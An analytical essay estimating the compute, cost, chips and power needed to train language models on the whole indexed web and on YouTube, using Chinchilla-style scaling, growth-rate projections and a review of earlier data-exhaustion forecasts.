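Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and tokens. The best models had about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a developer with D tokens should build a model with D/20 parameters. Training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, which makes the total computation

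$$C = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3\,D^{2}$$

Doubling the number of training tokens also doubles the compute needed for each one, so the total compute quadruples. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a model with 10 trillion parameters needs 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The formula gives 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP for that many tokens.

Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, was a test of the rule. Training it took about as much computation as training Gopher, an older model with four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6 per cent of the questions on a broad exam-style test, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher.

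The exponent of 2 is approximate. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how the best amount of data grows with computation. Two gave growth almost exactly as the square root of computation. The third gave growth as computation to the power 0.54, so doubling the data multiplies the computation by 3.6. An older rule had a power of 0.27, which would make the factor 13.

Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, training on the whole indexed web would take more than 100,000 times as much, which is a very long extrapolation. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", the paper that introduced the rule, reports signs that it overestimates the best model size at large compute budgets. If so, training on everything would take less compute than the rule implies.

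### The bill for text and for YouTube

Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, as the largest known AI data centre, with computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the site would perform 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year.

The table assumes one training pass and 20 tokens per parameter. The first row includes only the 20% of the indexed web that is probably worth using.

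| Training data | Trillion tokens | Trillion parameters | FLOP | Time on Colossus 2 | Cost (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable web text | 100 | 5 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 months | 2–3 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 25 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 4 years | 50–70 |
| YouTube, 100 tokens a second | 880 | 44 | 2.3 × 10²⁹ | 12 years | 150–210 |
| YouTube, 300 tokens a second | 2,650 | 130 | 2.1 × 10³⁰ | 110 years | 1,400–1,900 |

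Nvidia has published a training speed that helps check the 40 per cent figure. According to *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, its engineers trained a model with 2 trillion parameters on 12,288 GB300 chips and got 1,060 teraFLOP per second from each. The chip peaks at about 2,500 teraFLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the run achieved 42 per cent of that peak. If Nvidia used 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak, the share was 21 per cent.

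That system lost under 2 per cent of its efficiency when the number of chips tripled from 4,096 to 12,288, but Colossus 2 is much larger, with the capacity of about 600,000 GB300s. Long inputs slowed the system more. In a test on 512 chips, speed fell from 1,258 to 883 teraFLOP per second per chip as sequences grew from 8,000 to a million tokens. Training on long videos would probably lose some speed too.

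The costs in this section are based on a published estimate for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the company used 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days at an estimated 2.50 to 3.50 dollars per chip-hour, or 500 million to a billion dollars in total. Assuming each chip was a GB300 running at Nvidia's measured speed, a dollar bought between 1.1 and 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

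Training on the indexed web would cost about 320 billion dollars using H100s rented from Amazon at 5.97 dollars an hour. Buying 1.5 million H100s at 26,000 dollars each would cost 39 billion, not including servers, buildings and electricity, and the chips would be old by the end of the run. For comparison, Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Having a cheap model read and sort all the text beforehand would add less than 1 per cent to the cost.

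No developer would run one training job for four years. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates the economic limit at about nine months, and a longer run would miss improvements in training methods made after it started. Training on the whole indexed web in nine months would take 8.2 million H100s, or five and a half sites the size of Colossus 2.

Squaring the amount of data also magnifies any error in it. The upper end of the interval for the size of the indexed web is 16 times the lower end, so the computation varies by a factor of about 260, from three months to 70 years on Colossus 2.

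The video rows have a further problem. They give each video token as many parameters as a text token, although it probably has much less training value. If YouTube is worth only 190 trillion text tokens, as Epoch AI's central guess implies, the developer would want about 9.5 trillion parameters. Processing 2,650 trillion tokens with a model of that size would take

$$6 \times 9.5 \times 10^{12} \times 2.65 \times 10^{15} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{29} \text{ FLOP}$$

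That training would take eight years on Colossus 2 instead of 110 and cost about $100 billion to $140 billion. Nobody has measured the right model size for so much video, so either figure could be far off.

### Which input is scarce

Epoch AI finds that the computation used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of those runs has grown 3.5-fold a year. Under the 20-token rule, training data grows with the square root of computation, so developers who followed it would need about 2.2 times as much data each year.

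They have increased their datasets at about that rate. Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to around 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 and found that training datasets grew 2.4-fold a year, with an interval of 1.9 to 3.0. The stock of text grows by at most 10 per cent a year.

Training on all the available text can get cheaper each year even as the largest training runs outgrow the supply of text. Suppose the text grows by 10 per cent a year, the computation needed to train on it grows with the square of its size, and a dollar buys 40 per cent more computation each year. The cost of training on all of it then changes by a factor of 1.1² ÷ 1.4, or about 0.86, which is a fall of 14 per cent a year.

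Whether a training run exhausts the usable text on the indexed web depends on its size. A hundred thousand GB300s at Nvidia's measured speed would perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in the time OpenAI took to train GPT-6 Astra. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run that size should use 58 trillion of the web's 100 trillion usable tokens. A run with about three times as much computation would use all of them. Beyond that, a developer has to repeat text, generate more, or use the extra computation for something else.

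At 300 tokens per second of video, training on YouTube would take about 2,000 times the computation in that Astra estimate, so a developer would run out of computing power long before running out of video. Most of that surplus of video disappears if a second is worth only 22 text tokens.

### Models that are smaller than the rule implies

Most developers who publish their data volumes train models with far fewer than one parameter per 20 tokens. The last column of the table gives the computation that the squared rule would predict from the token count alone.

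| Model | Trillion training tokens | Billion active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Estimated FLOP | FLOP by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 15 | 405 | 37 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (2026) | 32 | 13 | 2,500 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 33 | 49 | 670 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) | 45 | 41 | 1,100 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ |

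DeepSeek published the sizes of its two models, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives their token counts. Other recent models have similar counts. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 in 2025, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout.

Inkling's total, which includes images, audio and video, is the largest of these. The largest disclosed set in 2024 was about 15 trillion, which implies growth of roughly 1.7-fold a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish totals for their best models, so the true maximum is probably higher.

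The cost of training a model of fixed size rises in proportion to the data. For a model the size of V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, one pass over the entire indexed web would take 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or three days on Colossus 2, and cost $100 million to $140 million. One pass over YouTube, at 300 tokens per second of video, would take 15 days. Training on everything is therefore already affordable for a company willing to use a small model. But a small model has limited room to store what it is trained on, so it would probably learn less per token from the last 400 trillion tokens than from earlier ones.

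Mixture-of-experts models fall between a fixed model and the 20-token rule. In *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nesov (2026) estimates how many training tokens per active parameter are useful. For an ordinary model, Nesov uses 40, based on Meta's measurements for Llama 3.1. For mixture-of-experts models, Nesov multiplies that number by three when one parameter in eight is active and by six when one in 30 is, using multipliers from *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025).

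With k tokens per active parameter, the formula for training compute becomes C = 6D² ÷ k. Compute still quadruples when the data doubles, but it starts from a lower level.

| Tokens per active parameter | Kind of model | FLOP for the indexed web | Time on Colossus 2 | Tokens that a 10²⁷-FLOP run can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Ordinary, by Hoffmann and colleagues | 8 × 10²⁸ | 4 years | 58 trillion |
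| 40 | Ordinary, by Meta's measurement | 4 × 10²⁸ | 2 years | 82 trillion |
| 120 | One parameter in eight active | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 8 months | 140 trillion |
| 240 | One parameter in 30 active | 6.5 × 10²⁷ | 4 months | 200 trillion |

Using less computation per token makes the web cheaper to train on, but it also uses up the text sooner. If Astra is a mixture-of-experts model with these ratios, its developers could already have trained on more text than the 100 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web.

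Separate evidence supports the direction of this effect. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that at each of five compute budgets, models with a smaller share of their parameters active did best with more total parameters but fewer active ones, and they reached a lower loss. With fewer active parameters, the same budget covers more training tokens.

The exact ratio of data to parameters is less certain. A commenter on Nesov's post cited a newer scaling law, Farseer, to argue that the best ratio keeps rising with computation. Nesov replied that Farseer's experiments stop at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and that a roughly stable ratio is the better guess. If the commenter is right, the computation needed grows more slowly than the square of the data, and the text runs out even sooner.

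Developers who expect heavy use may also train a small model on far more data than gives the best result for the training budget, because a model with fewer parameters costs less to run. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on nearly 100 times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, and the 70-billion version on 10 times. They consider five times the compute-optimal number reasonable for the largest models. At a fixed training budget, that requires √5 times as much data, or about 2.2 times.

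When text runs short, a developer must divide the extra computation between a larger model and more training passes. Nesov assumes that 200 trillion unique tokens exist and splits any shortfall evenly between the two. A run of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with one parameter in eight active would ideally use 350 trillion tokens, 1.75 times the supply. The developer would instead use a model 1.32 times as large and make 1.32 passes over the text, since 1.32 × 1.32 is about 1.75.

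Chai and Xiong found that roughly the same even split worked best in their experiments, until the loss stopped improving. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that beyond some point more repetition does harm, and that the computation is better used on a larger model.

### Computation that doesn't need the web

The squared rule covers only pre-training. Developers then spend additional computation on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The model generates most of this training material itself, so this stage is limited by the supply of good tasks and reliable grading rather than by the amount of web text.

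According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each generation of OpenAI's GPT models before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times the computation of the previous one. GPT-5, however, used less pre-training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

Chips were scarce at the time. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total, including those serving customers. Researchers had also found that they could improve models more cheaply by adding computation after pre-training. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it learned to scale up post-training.

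The shift to reinforcement learning weakens the link between computation and data. If a developer devotes half of a run's computation to reinforcement learning, the other half needs only 71 per cent as much text as the whole run would have, because the need for text grows with the square root of computation. Total training computation can therefore grow fivefold in a year while the demand for text grows much less.

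Final training runs are also only part of the spending, and the tables above leave out the cost of experiments. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more total computation to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because the company's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### What training on video adds

The 20 million hours of video behind Nvidia's Cosmos models are the largest disclosed collection mentioned here and equal 0.8 per cent of YouTube's running time. Nvidia counted 9,000 trillion tokens in them, or 125,000 per second, which is more than 400 times Gemini's high-resolution rate. At Epoch AI's 22 text-token equivalents per second, the same footage is equivalent to 1.6 trillion text tokens. Headline token counts for video therefore can't be compared with those for text.

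In V-JEPA 2, Meta (2025) trained a model on over a million hours of video to predict missing parts of a scene. The model predicts a compressed description of each part instead of its pixels, so it doesn't have to learn details such as every leaf and shadow. After further training on only 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan the movements of robot arms that picked up and placed objects in laboratories new to it. This is good evidence that ordinary video can substitute for scarce robot data.

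Training on video also seems to teach models a kind of visual reasoning. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2025 that Veo 3, a video generator, could trace routes through simple mazes and pick out objects in a picture without having been trained for those tasks. It solved them by generating a video of the solution, so the result is little evidence of whether training on the same footage would improve a language model's answers to written questions.

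The closest evidence on how adding video affects a model's language ability comes from experiments with other kinds of data by Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023), which Villalobos and colleagues cite. They found that text and other data can reinforce each other when a model trains on an even mix. The experiments used models of up to 30 billion parameters and included speech, images and computer code, but no video. A direct test would train two large models on the same text and add video to only one of them.

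Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that video and images could add about 440 trillion tokens if they did help. It assumed about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online, with each image or second worth 22 text tokens. Public audio would add at most another 50 trillion to 100 trillion. After accounting for better data efficiency and other uncertainties, Epoch AI estimated a total of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens by 2030. Under the squared rule, that 50-fold range corresponds to training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, which differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

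Even if images and video don't improve a model's language, developers have a reason to train on them, because customers want models that can read a screen or follow a demonstration. Epoch AI found that images made up 10 to 40 per cent of the training data of multimodal models. To relieve a shortage of text, the share would have to be far higher, and training on this data would have to improve the model's writing and reasoning. Neither the robot results nor the maze results show that it can.

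### Generating the missing data

A developer can also pay people to write new text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people writing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, or nearly 90 trillion tokens. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars, several times the cost of training on the entire indexed web.

A model can write text much more cheaply than people can, but the text has to be good enough to train a better model. Epoch AI's cost estimate assumes that the new model is trained with ten times as much computation as the model generating its data. Earlier work had found that letting a model reason step by step, with ten times the computation of a direct answer, improves its output about as much as training it with ten times the computation. The older model can therefore write text good enough to train the new one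 if it uses ten times as much computation on each token.

The computation follows from the 20-token rule. If the new model has N parameters and trains on D tokens, the older one has N ÷ √10 parameters, because size grows with the square root of computation. Running a model takes two FLOP per parameter per token, so generating the dataset takes

$$10 \times 2 \times \frac{N}{\sqrt{10}} \times D \approx 6.3\,ND$$

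Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND floating-point operations, and generating all of those tokens would roughly double the total. The extra computation looks modest beside Epoch AI's trend of 5× growth per year, which doubles the computation of the largest runs every five months. For a dataset the size of the indexed web, however, generating the data would add 50 billion to 70 billion dollars.

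The actual cost could be much higher. Because memory is slow, a FLOP costs more when generating text than when training. The calculation also assumes that the developer keeps everything the model writes. If it kept only one draft in five, generation would cost five times as much, bringing the total to about six times the cost of training alone. DeepMind used about 100 times as much computation to simulate games for its Go program AlphaGo Zero as it used to train the program.

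Generated data is most useful for code and mathematics, where a program can test the output and discard the failures. Essays have no such test, and an unreliable grader lets more mistakes through as the volume grows. Epoch AI left generated data out of its main 2024 forecast for that reason, and at the time knew of no successful use of the full method in pre-training a leading model.

### Time, chips and power

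Even with unlimited chips, training has a minimum duration. The software updates the model after each batch of data and can't start the next batch until the update is done. Each batch also has to pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards.

Epoch AI estimated at least 110 microseconds per layer, from eight consecutive matrix multiplications of nearly 14 microseconds each. With 120 microseconds and batches of 60 million tokens, it calculated that nine months would be enough to train a model of 700 trillion parameters, a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. That implies about 850 layers. Using Epoch AI's assumption that the number of layers grows with the cube root of the parameters, the 25-trillion-parameter model for the indexed web would have about 280. Its data would make 8.5 million batches, and the minimum time is

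$$8.5 \times 10^{6} \times 280 \times 120 \times 10^{-6} \text{ s} \approx 290{,}000 \text{ s}$$

or a little over three days. YouTube at 300 tokens a second would take at least a month. Slower links between separate servers could more than triple both times, but they would still fit within nine months. The four years for text and 110 years for video reflect a shortage of chips at one site and have almost nothing to do with this limit.

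The chips are harder to find. Training on YouTube in nine months, at 300 tokens per second of video, would take about 220 million H100-equivalents, against 8.2 million for the indexed web. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that one developer might be able to devote 100 million to a single run by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The projection assumed that a leading company would own 10 to 40 per cent of the world's data-centre chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, near the bottom of that range.

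Chip factories can't simply switch more of their output to AI. Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. It had identified the same two constraints in an earlier projection, which assumed that production would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year.

Epoch AI expected electrical power to limit training first. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts, including power for cooling and other equipment. It assumed that by 2030 chips would be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double that efficiency, and training runs would last three times as long, so the same amount of computation would need 1/24 of the power.

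On those assumptions, training on the indexed web needs about 2.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, so one site might be enough. Training on YouTube at 300 tokens a second needs about 59 gigawatts, nearly three times the average power use of all American data centres in 2024. That is also more than Epoch AI's upper limit of 45 gigawatts for a training run spread across many sites.

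The record for power capacity at one data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Meta's Hyperion site should have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, and could train a model on the indexed web in about 20 months. Infobae reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI's next training run to use 400,000 chips, which would draw about 1.2 gigawatts.

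Considering all the limits together, Epoch AI judged that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. One pass over the indexed web under the 20-token rule would use 40 per cent of that. One pass over YouTube would need slightly more than the full amount at Gemini's default resolution, and about ten times as much at high resolution.

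## Projecting the growth rates and checking past forecasts

The costs so far apply to the content, chips and prices of 2025 and 2026. A yearly factor carries them forward. If data grows by g a year and hardware price-performance by h, the cost of indexing everything from scratch changes each year by

$$\frac{1+g}{1+h}$$

Compute-optimal training takes computation that grows with the square of the data, so the cost of training on everything changes by

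$$\frac{(1+g)^2}{1+h}$$

Both formulas assume that the team keeps the same indexing model, video settings and ratio of tokens to parameters, and neither accounts for improvements in software.

### Break-even rates

A bill stays level when its factor equals 1, which happens for indexing when g equals h and for training when (1 + g)² equals 1 + h. The break-even growth rate for training is therefore √(1 + h) − 1. The table uses Epoch AI's central estimate of hardware improvement and both ends of its interval.

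| Hardware improvement per year | Data growth above which indexing gets dearer | Data growth above which training gets dearer |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 36% | 17% |
| 49% | 49% | 22% |
| 66% | 66% | 29% |

The next table applies the rule to three growth rates. The main figures assume hardware improvement of 49 per cent, and those in brackets assume 36 and 66 per cent.

| Data | Growth per year | Yearly change in indexing cost | Yearly change in training cost |
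|---|---|---|---|
| Online text, upper estimate | 10% | −26% (−19% to −34%) | −19% (−11% to −27%) |
| YouTube's footage | 11% | −26% (−18% to −33%) | −17% (−9% to −26%) |
| YouTube's upload rate, 2011 to 2019 | 34% | −10% (−1% to −19%) | +21% (+32% to +8%) |

Small yearly differences add up. After ten years at the central rates, indexing all online text would cost about 1/21 of what it does now, and training on it about 1/8. If data grew at 34 per cent a year, indexing would still cost only about a third as much as it does now, but training would cost six and a half times as much.

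The 34 per cent row is hypothetical. Uploads rose from 48 hours a minute in 2011 to 500 in 2019, but they had already reached 400 by July 2015, so most of the growth came in the first four years. The rate also describes new uploads, and the total stock would grow that fast only if uploads kept accelerating for many years. For a team that indexes only new uploads, the growth rate of uploads is the right one to use.

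Growth in text will probably slow. Villalobos and colleagues projected in 2022 that the stock of language data would grow by 7 per cent a year at first, slowing to 1 per cent by 2100 as the share of people online levels off. At 1 per cent growth, the costs of training and indexing both fall by about 32 per cent a year, even though training cost rises with the square of the data.

The rule works badly for single years because hardware improves in jumps. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23 per cent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91 per cent more than those bought in 2024. With text growing by 10 per cent a year, training on all of it would have become 2 per cent cheaper in 2024 and 37 per cent cheaper in 2025.

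Jobs that mostly generate text are another exception, because memory bandwidth per dollar has improved by only about 7 per cent a year. A team that translated all of a text collection growing at 10 per cent a year could, in the worst case, see its bill rise by 3 per cent a year.

### When a run on all of YouTube becomes feasible

Training on YouTube's footage at Gemini's default of 100 tokens per second would take about 2.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Projecting when a run could reach that size requires an estimate of the largest run today. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the largest run of 2026, close to the 10²⁷ implied by the reported chip count for GPT-6 Astra. If the largest run in mid-2026 uses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the largest run has to grow about 177-fold to train on YouTube's footage.

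YouTube keeps growing in the meantime, so the target moves. If the largest run grows by a factor a each year, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_{\text{video}} / C_{\text{now}})}{\ln a - 2\ln(1+g)}$$

where C_video is the computation the video run needs today and C_now is the computation in the largest current run. On the recent trend of fivefold growth a year, a is 5. With g = 0.11, the wait is 5.18 ÷ (1.61 − 0.21), or 3.7 years, which gives early 2030. If developers never raise their budgets, computation grows only with price-performance. Then a is 1.49, the wait is 5.18 ÷ (0.40 − 0.21), or about 27 years, and the date is 2053.

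A surprisingly large part of that gap comes from YouTube's growth. If the site stopped growing today, the wait would be 3.2 years if spending rises fast and 13 years if it doesn't. New uploads add six months to the first figure and 14 years to the second, because chips have to improve faster than the square of the data grows before they can start to catch up.

At high resolution (300 tokens per second), the run would become feasible in autumn 2031 on the fivefold trend and in about 2065 on a fixed budget. A developer who sized the model for video's lower training value, as in the smaller estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, could do a high-resolution run by the end of 2029.

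Two trends suggest that 2030 is too early for the default run. Longer training has supplied about a third of the growth in computation since 2018, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach the economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Unless developers then make up the difference with more chips, annual growth would fall from fivefold to about 2.9-fold, and the date would move to mid-2032. Data centres are also growing more slowly than training runs. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. If the largest run grew only that fast, the date would be late 2031.

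Nesov expects a sharper slowdown, with the largest run reaching 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031. The 2031 run would be nearly large enough to train on all of YouTube as it is today. But YouTube would have grown by two thirds by then, raising the requirement to 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. On this path, a run on all of YouTube becomes feasible in about 2033.

Cost would also be a problem. If the fivefold trend continues and chips improve by 49 per cent a year, the 2030 run would cost roughly 75 billion to 105 billion dollars at 2030 prices for computation, about two to two and a half times what Anthropic now spends on all its computing in a year.

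Software also improves while developers wait. In Filan's interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. His example was GPT-2, a language model that cost OpenAI perhaps $100,000 to train in 2019. Five years later, Andrej Karpathy trained an equivalent for about $700. Better methods make it more likely that a developer will get the result it wants without using all of YouTube, though they don't reduce the FLOP needed to process every second of YouTube with a model of a given size.

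### How older forecasts turned out

Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, tracked 60 analogue and digital technologies from 1986 to 2007. They made no forecast, but the growth rates they measured show that computing outgrew data long before the AI boom. The world's general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58 per cent a year, stored information by 23 per cent and two-way telecommunication by 28 per cent.

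In 2007 people could store 2.9 × 10²⁰ bytes and their computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions a second, so all the world's computers would have needed about 45 seconds to carry out one instruction for every stored byte. The growth rates imply that doing the same for the data stored in 1986 would have taken that year's computers about 2.4 hours. The time needed for a job that grew with the square of the data would also have fallen, but only by 4 per cent a year.

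These rates can't be used as g and h, because the 58 per cent includes people buying more computers as well as better ones, and the 23 per cent covers everything people stored, including private files and duplicates. *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (2023) reports that later growth in internet traffic agrees very well with the 28 per cent rate for telecommunication, but warns that steady exponential growth may not continue.

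#### YouTube uploads

Stephens, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Big Data*, compared the future data needs of genetics with those of astronomy, Twitter and YouTube. They projected that YouTube uploads would grow from 300 hours of video a minute to between 1,000 and 1,700 hours a minute by 2025, or 500 million to 900 million hours a year. That required growth of 13 to 19 per cent a year, which looked cautious because uploads were then growing by more than half each year.

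The forecast was too high. The last official upload rate, which Hale reported in 2019, was 500 hours a minute, and the earlier estimates from the number and length of videos give about 430 to 640 hours a minute in 2025. The bottom of the forecast range is 1.6 to 2.3 times those estimates. If 500 is right for 2025, uploads grew by about 5 per cent a year over the decade.

Nobody outside YouTube can determine the number, since the limits on automated access also hamper TubeStats, the public dashboard where Zheng and colleagues publish estimates of yearly uploads. Those estimates count videos instead of hours, so a forecaster who relied on them would have seen growth speeding up.

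#### All the data in the world

IDC, a market research firm, publishes the best-known forecasts of how much data people and machines create and copy each year. In 2018 it estimated 33 zettabytes (33 billion terabytes) for that year and forecast 175 for 2025, according to Seagate, the disk-drive maker that sponsored the report. According to Newsfile, IDC in 2021 put the 2020 total at 64.2 zettabytes and forecast growth of 23 per cent a year to 2025, which would bring the total to about 181 zettabytes.

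In *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, IDC's chief executive, Larini (2026), put the 2025 total at 6.9 petabytes a second, or about 218 zettabytes a year. By that figure, the 2018 forecast was about 20 per cent too low and the 2021 forecast about 17 per cent too low, which is good for forecasts made seven and four years ahead.

However, IDC produced both the forecasts and the figures used to check them. It revised its assumptions and calculations in 2021, and some of the near-doubling between 2018 and 2020 may come from its methods. Larini's figure for 2025 comes from a forecast that IDC (2025) published in May of that year, so it was partly a projection.

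Larini expects 17.1 petabytes a second in 2029, which is growth of about 25 per cent a year. If g were 25 per cent, training on everything would get 6 per cent more expensive each year. But Larini also says that only a tenth of the total is original, and the total includes data that people consume, such as the stream sent each time someone watches a film. Copies and repeat viewings give a model nothing new to learn.

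Stephens and colleagues guessed too high and IDC too low, probably in part because they were forecasting different things. IDC's forecast included copies made by machines, which grow with the amount of equipment. Stephens and colleagues forecast hours of uploaded video, which have depended on how much people film and choose to publish.

#### The date when text runs out

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues first forecast when training datasets would use up the available data. They projected dataset sizes in two ways, from past growth in datasets and from expected growth in computation. Epoch posted the median dates on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. The brackets show 90 per cent intervals.

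| Data | If datasets follow their past growth | If datasets follow computation |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023–2025) | 2024 (2023–2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028–2039) | 2040 (2034–2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037–2062) | 2038 (2032–2049) |

The forecast date for running out of high-quality text has passed, and datasets have kept growing. The researchers had estimated the stock of such text at about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 trillion to 17 trillion. At 0.8 words per token, that is about 11 trillion tokens, or 21 trillion at the top of the range. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion two years later. Datasets reached the estimated stock on schedule, but the estimate was far too small.

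Villalobos and colleagues explained the error in 2024. They had assumed that about half of any good dataset had to come from books, scientific papers and similar sources. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than those sources, which raised their estimate of the amount of good text about fivefold. Experiments with training on the same text several times raised the estimated effective amount by another factor of two to five.

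"Will we run out of data?" (2024) gives a median date of 2028 for using all public text, with an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032. Its projected training run for that date is about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the largest run was 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in mid-2026 and computation keeps growing fivefold a year, a run of that size would arrive in autumn 2028, consistent with the forecast.

Published dataset sizes are well below the trend. A dataset that grew 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would reach about 145 trillion by late 2026, but the largest disclosed total is 45 trillion. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the companies with the largest training runs don't publish their totals.

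Villalobos and colleagues also estimated that if developers trained smaller models on more data, text would run out in 2027 with five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, and in 2025 with 100 times. No dataset disclosed in 2025 came close to the 400 trillion effective tokens that the 2025 date required. The 2027 date looks more plausible, since mixture-of-experts models need more tokens per active parameter. Nesov estimates that the largest model of 2026 had enough text, but that shortages start in 2027. By the same estimate, the largest run of 2028 would ideally use 4.5 times as much text as exists, and the largest run of 2031 would use 15 times as much. If fewer unique tokens exist than the 200 trillion Nesov assumes, the shortage may already have begun.

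Running short of text need not stop progress. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that a developer with a fixed 300 trillion tokens could keep improving its models by making them larger, until the gains level off at the equivalent of about 100 times more compute-optimal computation. Developers have also used their chips to train models to reason. Epoch AI reports that the leading score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Extra text has not guaranteed a better model. Transformer reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller.

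#### Training computation

At least one old forecast of training computation was close. Filan recalled a story that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in about 2021, in which the best model of 2024 had taken 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimated the same figure for Google's Gemini Ultra. Sevilla warned that this estimate could be wrong by a factor of five, so the match is partly luck. On the current trend, though, a fivefold error in computation would put the forecast off by only a year.

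### What could break the projection

#### Cameras that never stop

The projection bases g on what people publish, so its estimate would no longer hold if people recorded everything. If the image sensors made in 2020 recorded continuously and their owners shared one ten-thousandth of the footage, that share alone would add more than twice YouTube's present stock every year.

In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people have spoken about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ words in total, several hundred times as many as the indexed web contains. They said the model behind this estimate was among those they trusted least. They also thought the public was very far from accepting the recording of all messages, phone calls and meetings.

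Either change would mainly cause a jump in the stock rather than a lasting rise in g. People have a fixed number of hours to talk, so once most of them are recording, recorded speech grows about as fast as the population. Chip improvement takes ln k ÷ ln(1 + h) years to offset the effect of a one-off k-fold jump on the indexing bill, and twice as long for the training bill. If h is 49 per cent, a tenfold jump takes under six years to offset for indexing and more than eleven for training.

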